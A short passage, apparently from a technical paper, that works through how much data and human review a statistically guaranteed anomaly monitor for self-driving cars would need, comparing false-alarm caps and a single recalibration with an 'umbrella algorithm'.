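In every row, the system needed about 354 unfamiliar inputs. If those inputs were the hazards in the running example, one car would take almost seven years to encounter that many, and its monitor would raise an alarm every minute until then. Afterwards, people would still have to watch about 34 hours of quiet driving a week. The method suits a hospital where experts already review many unusual scans, but not a car whose hazards are this rare.

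A team could reverse the method to limit false alarms, since normal segments are plentiful. But under a 0.1% cap, the same safety margin would require about a million normal segments, or two years of driving. It requires this much data because, like the earlier Hoeffding bound, it is loose for rates near zero, and because it must hold at all times and for all thresholds at once. A single recalibration with the umbrella algorithm requires only 50 hours of driving.
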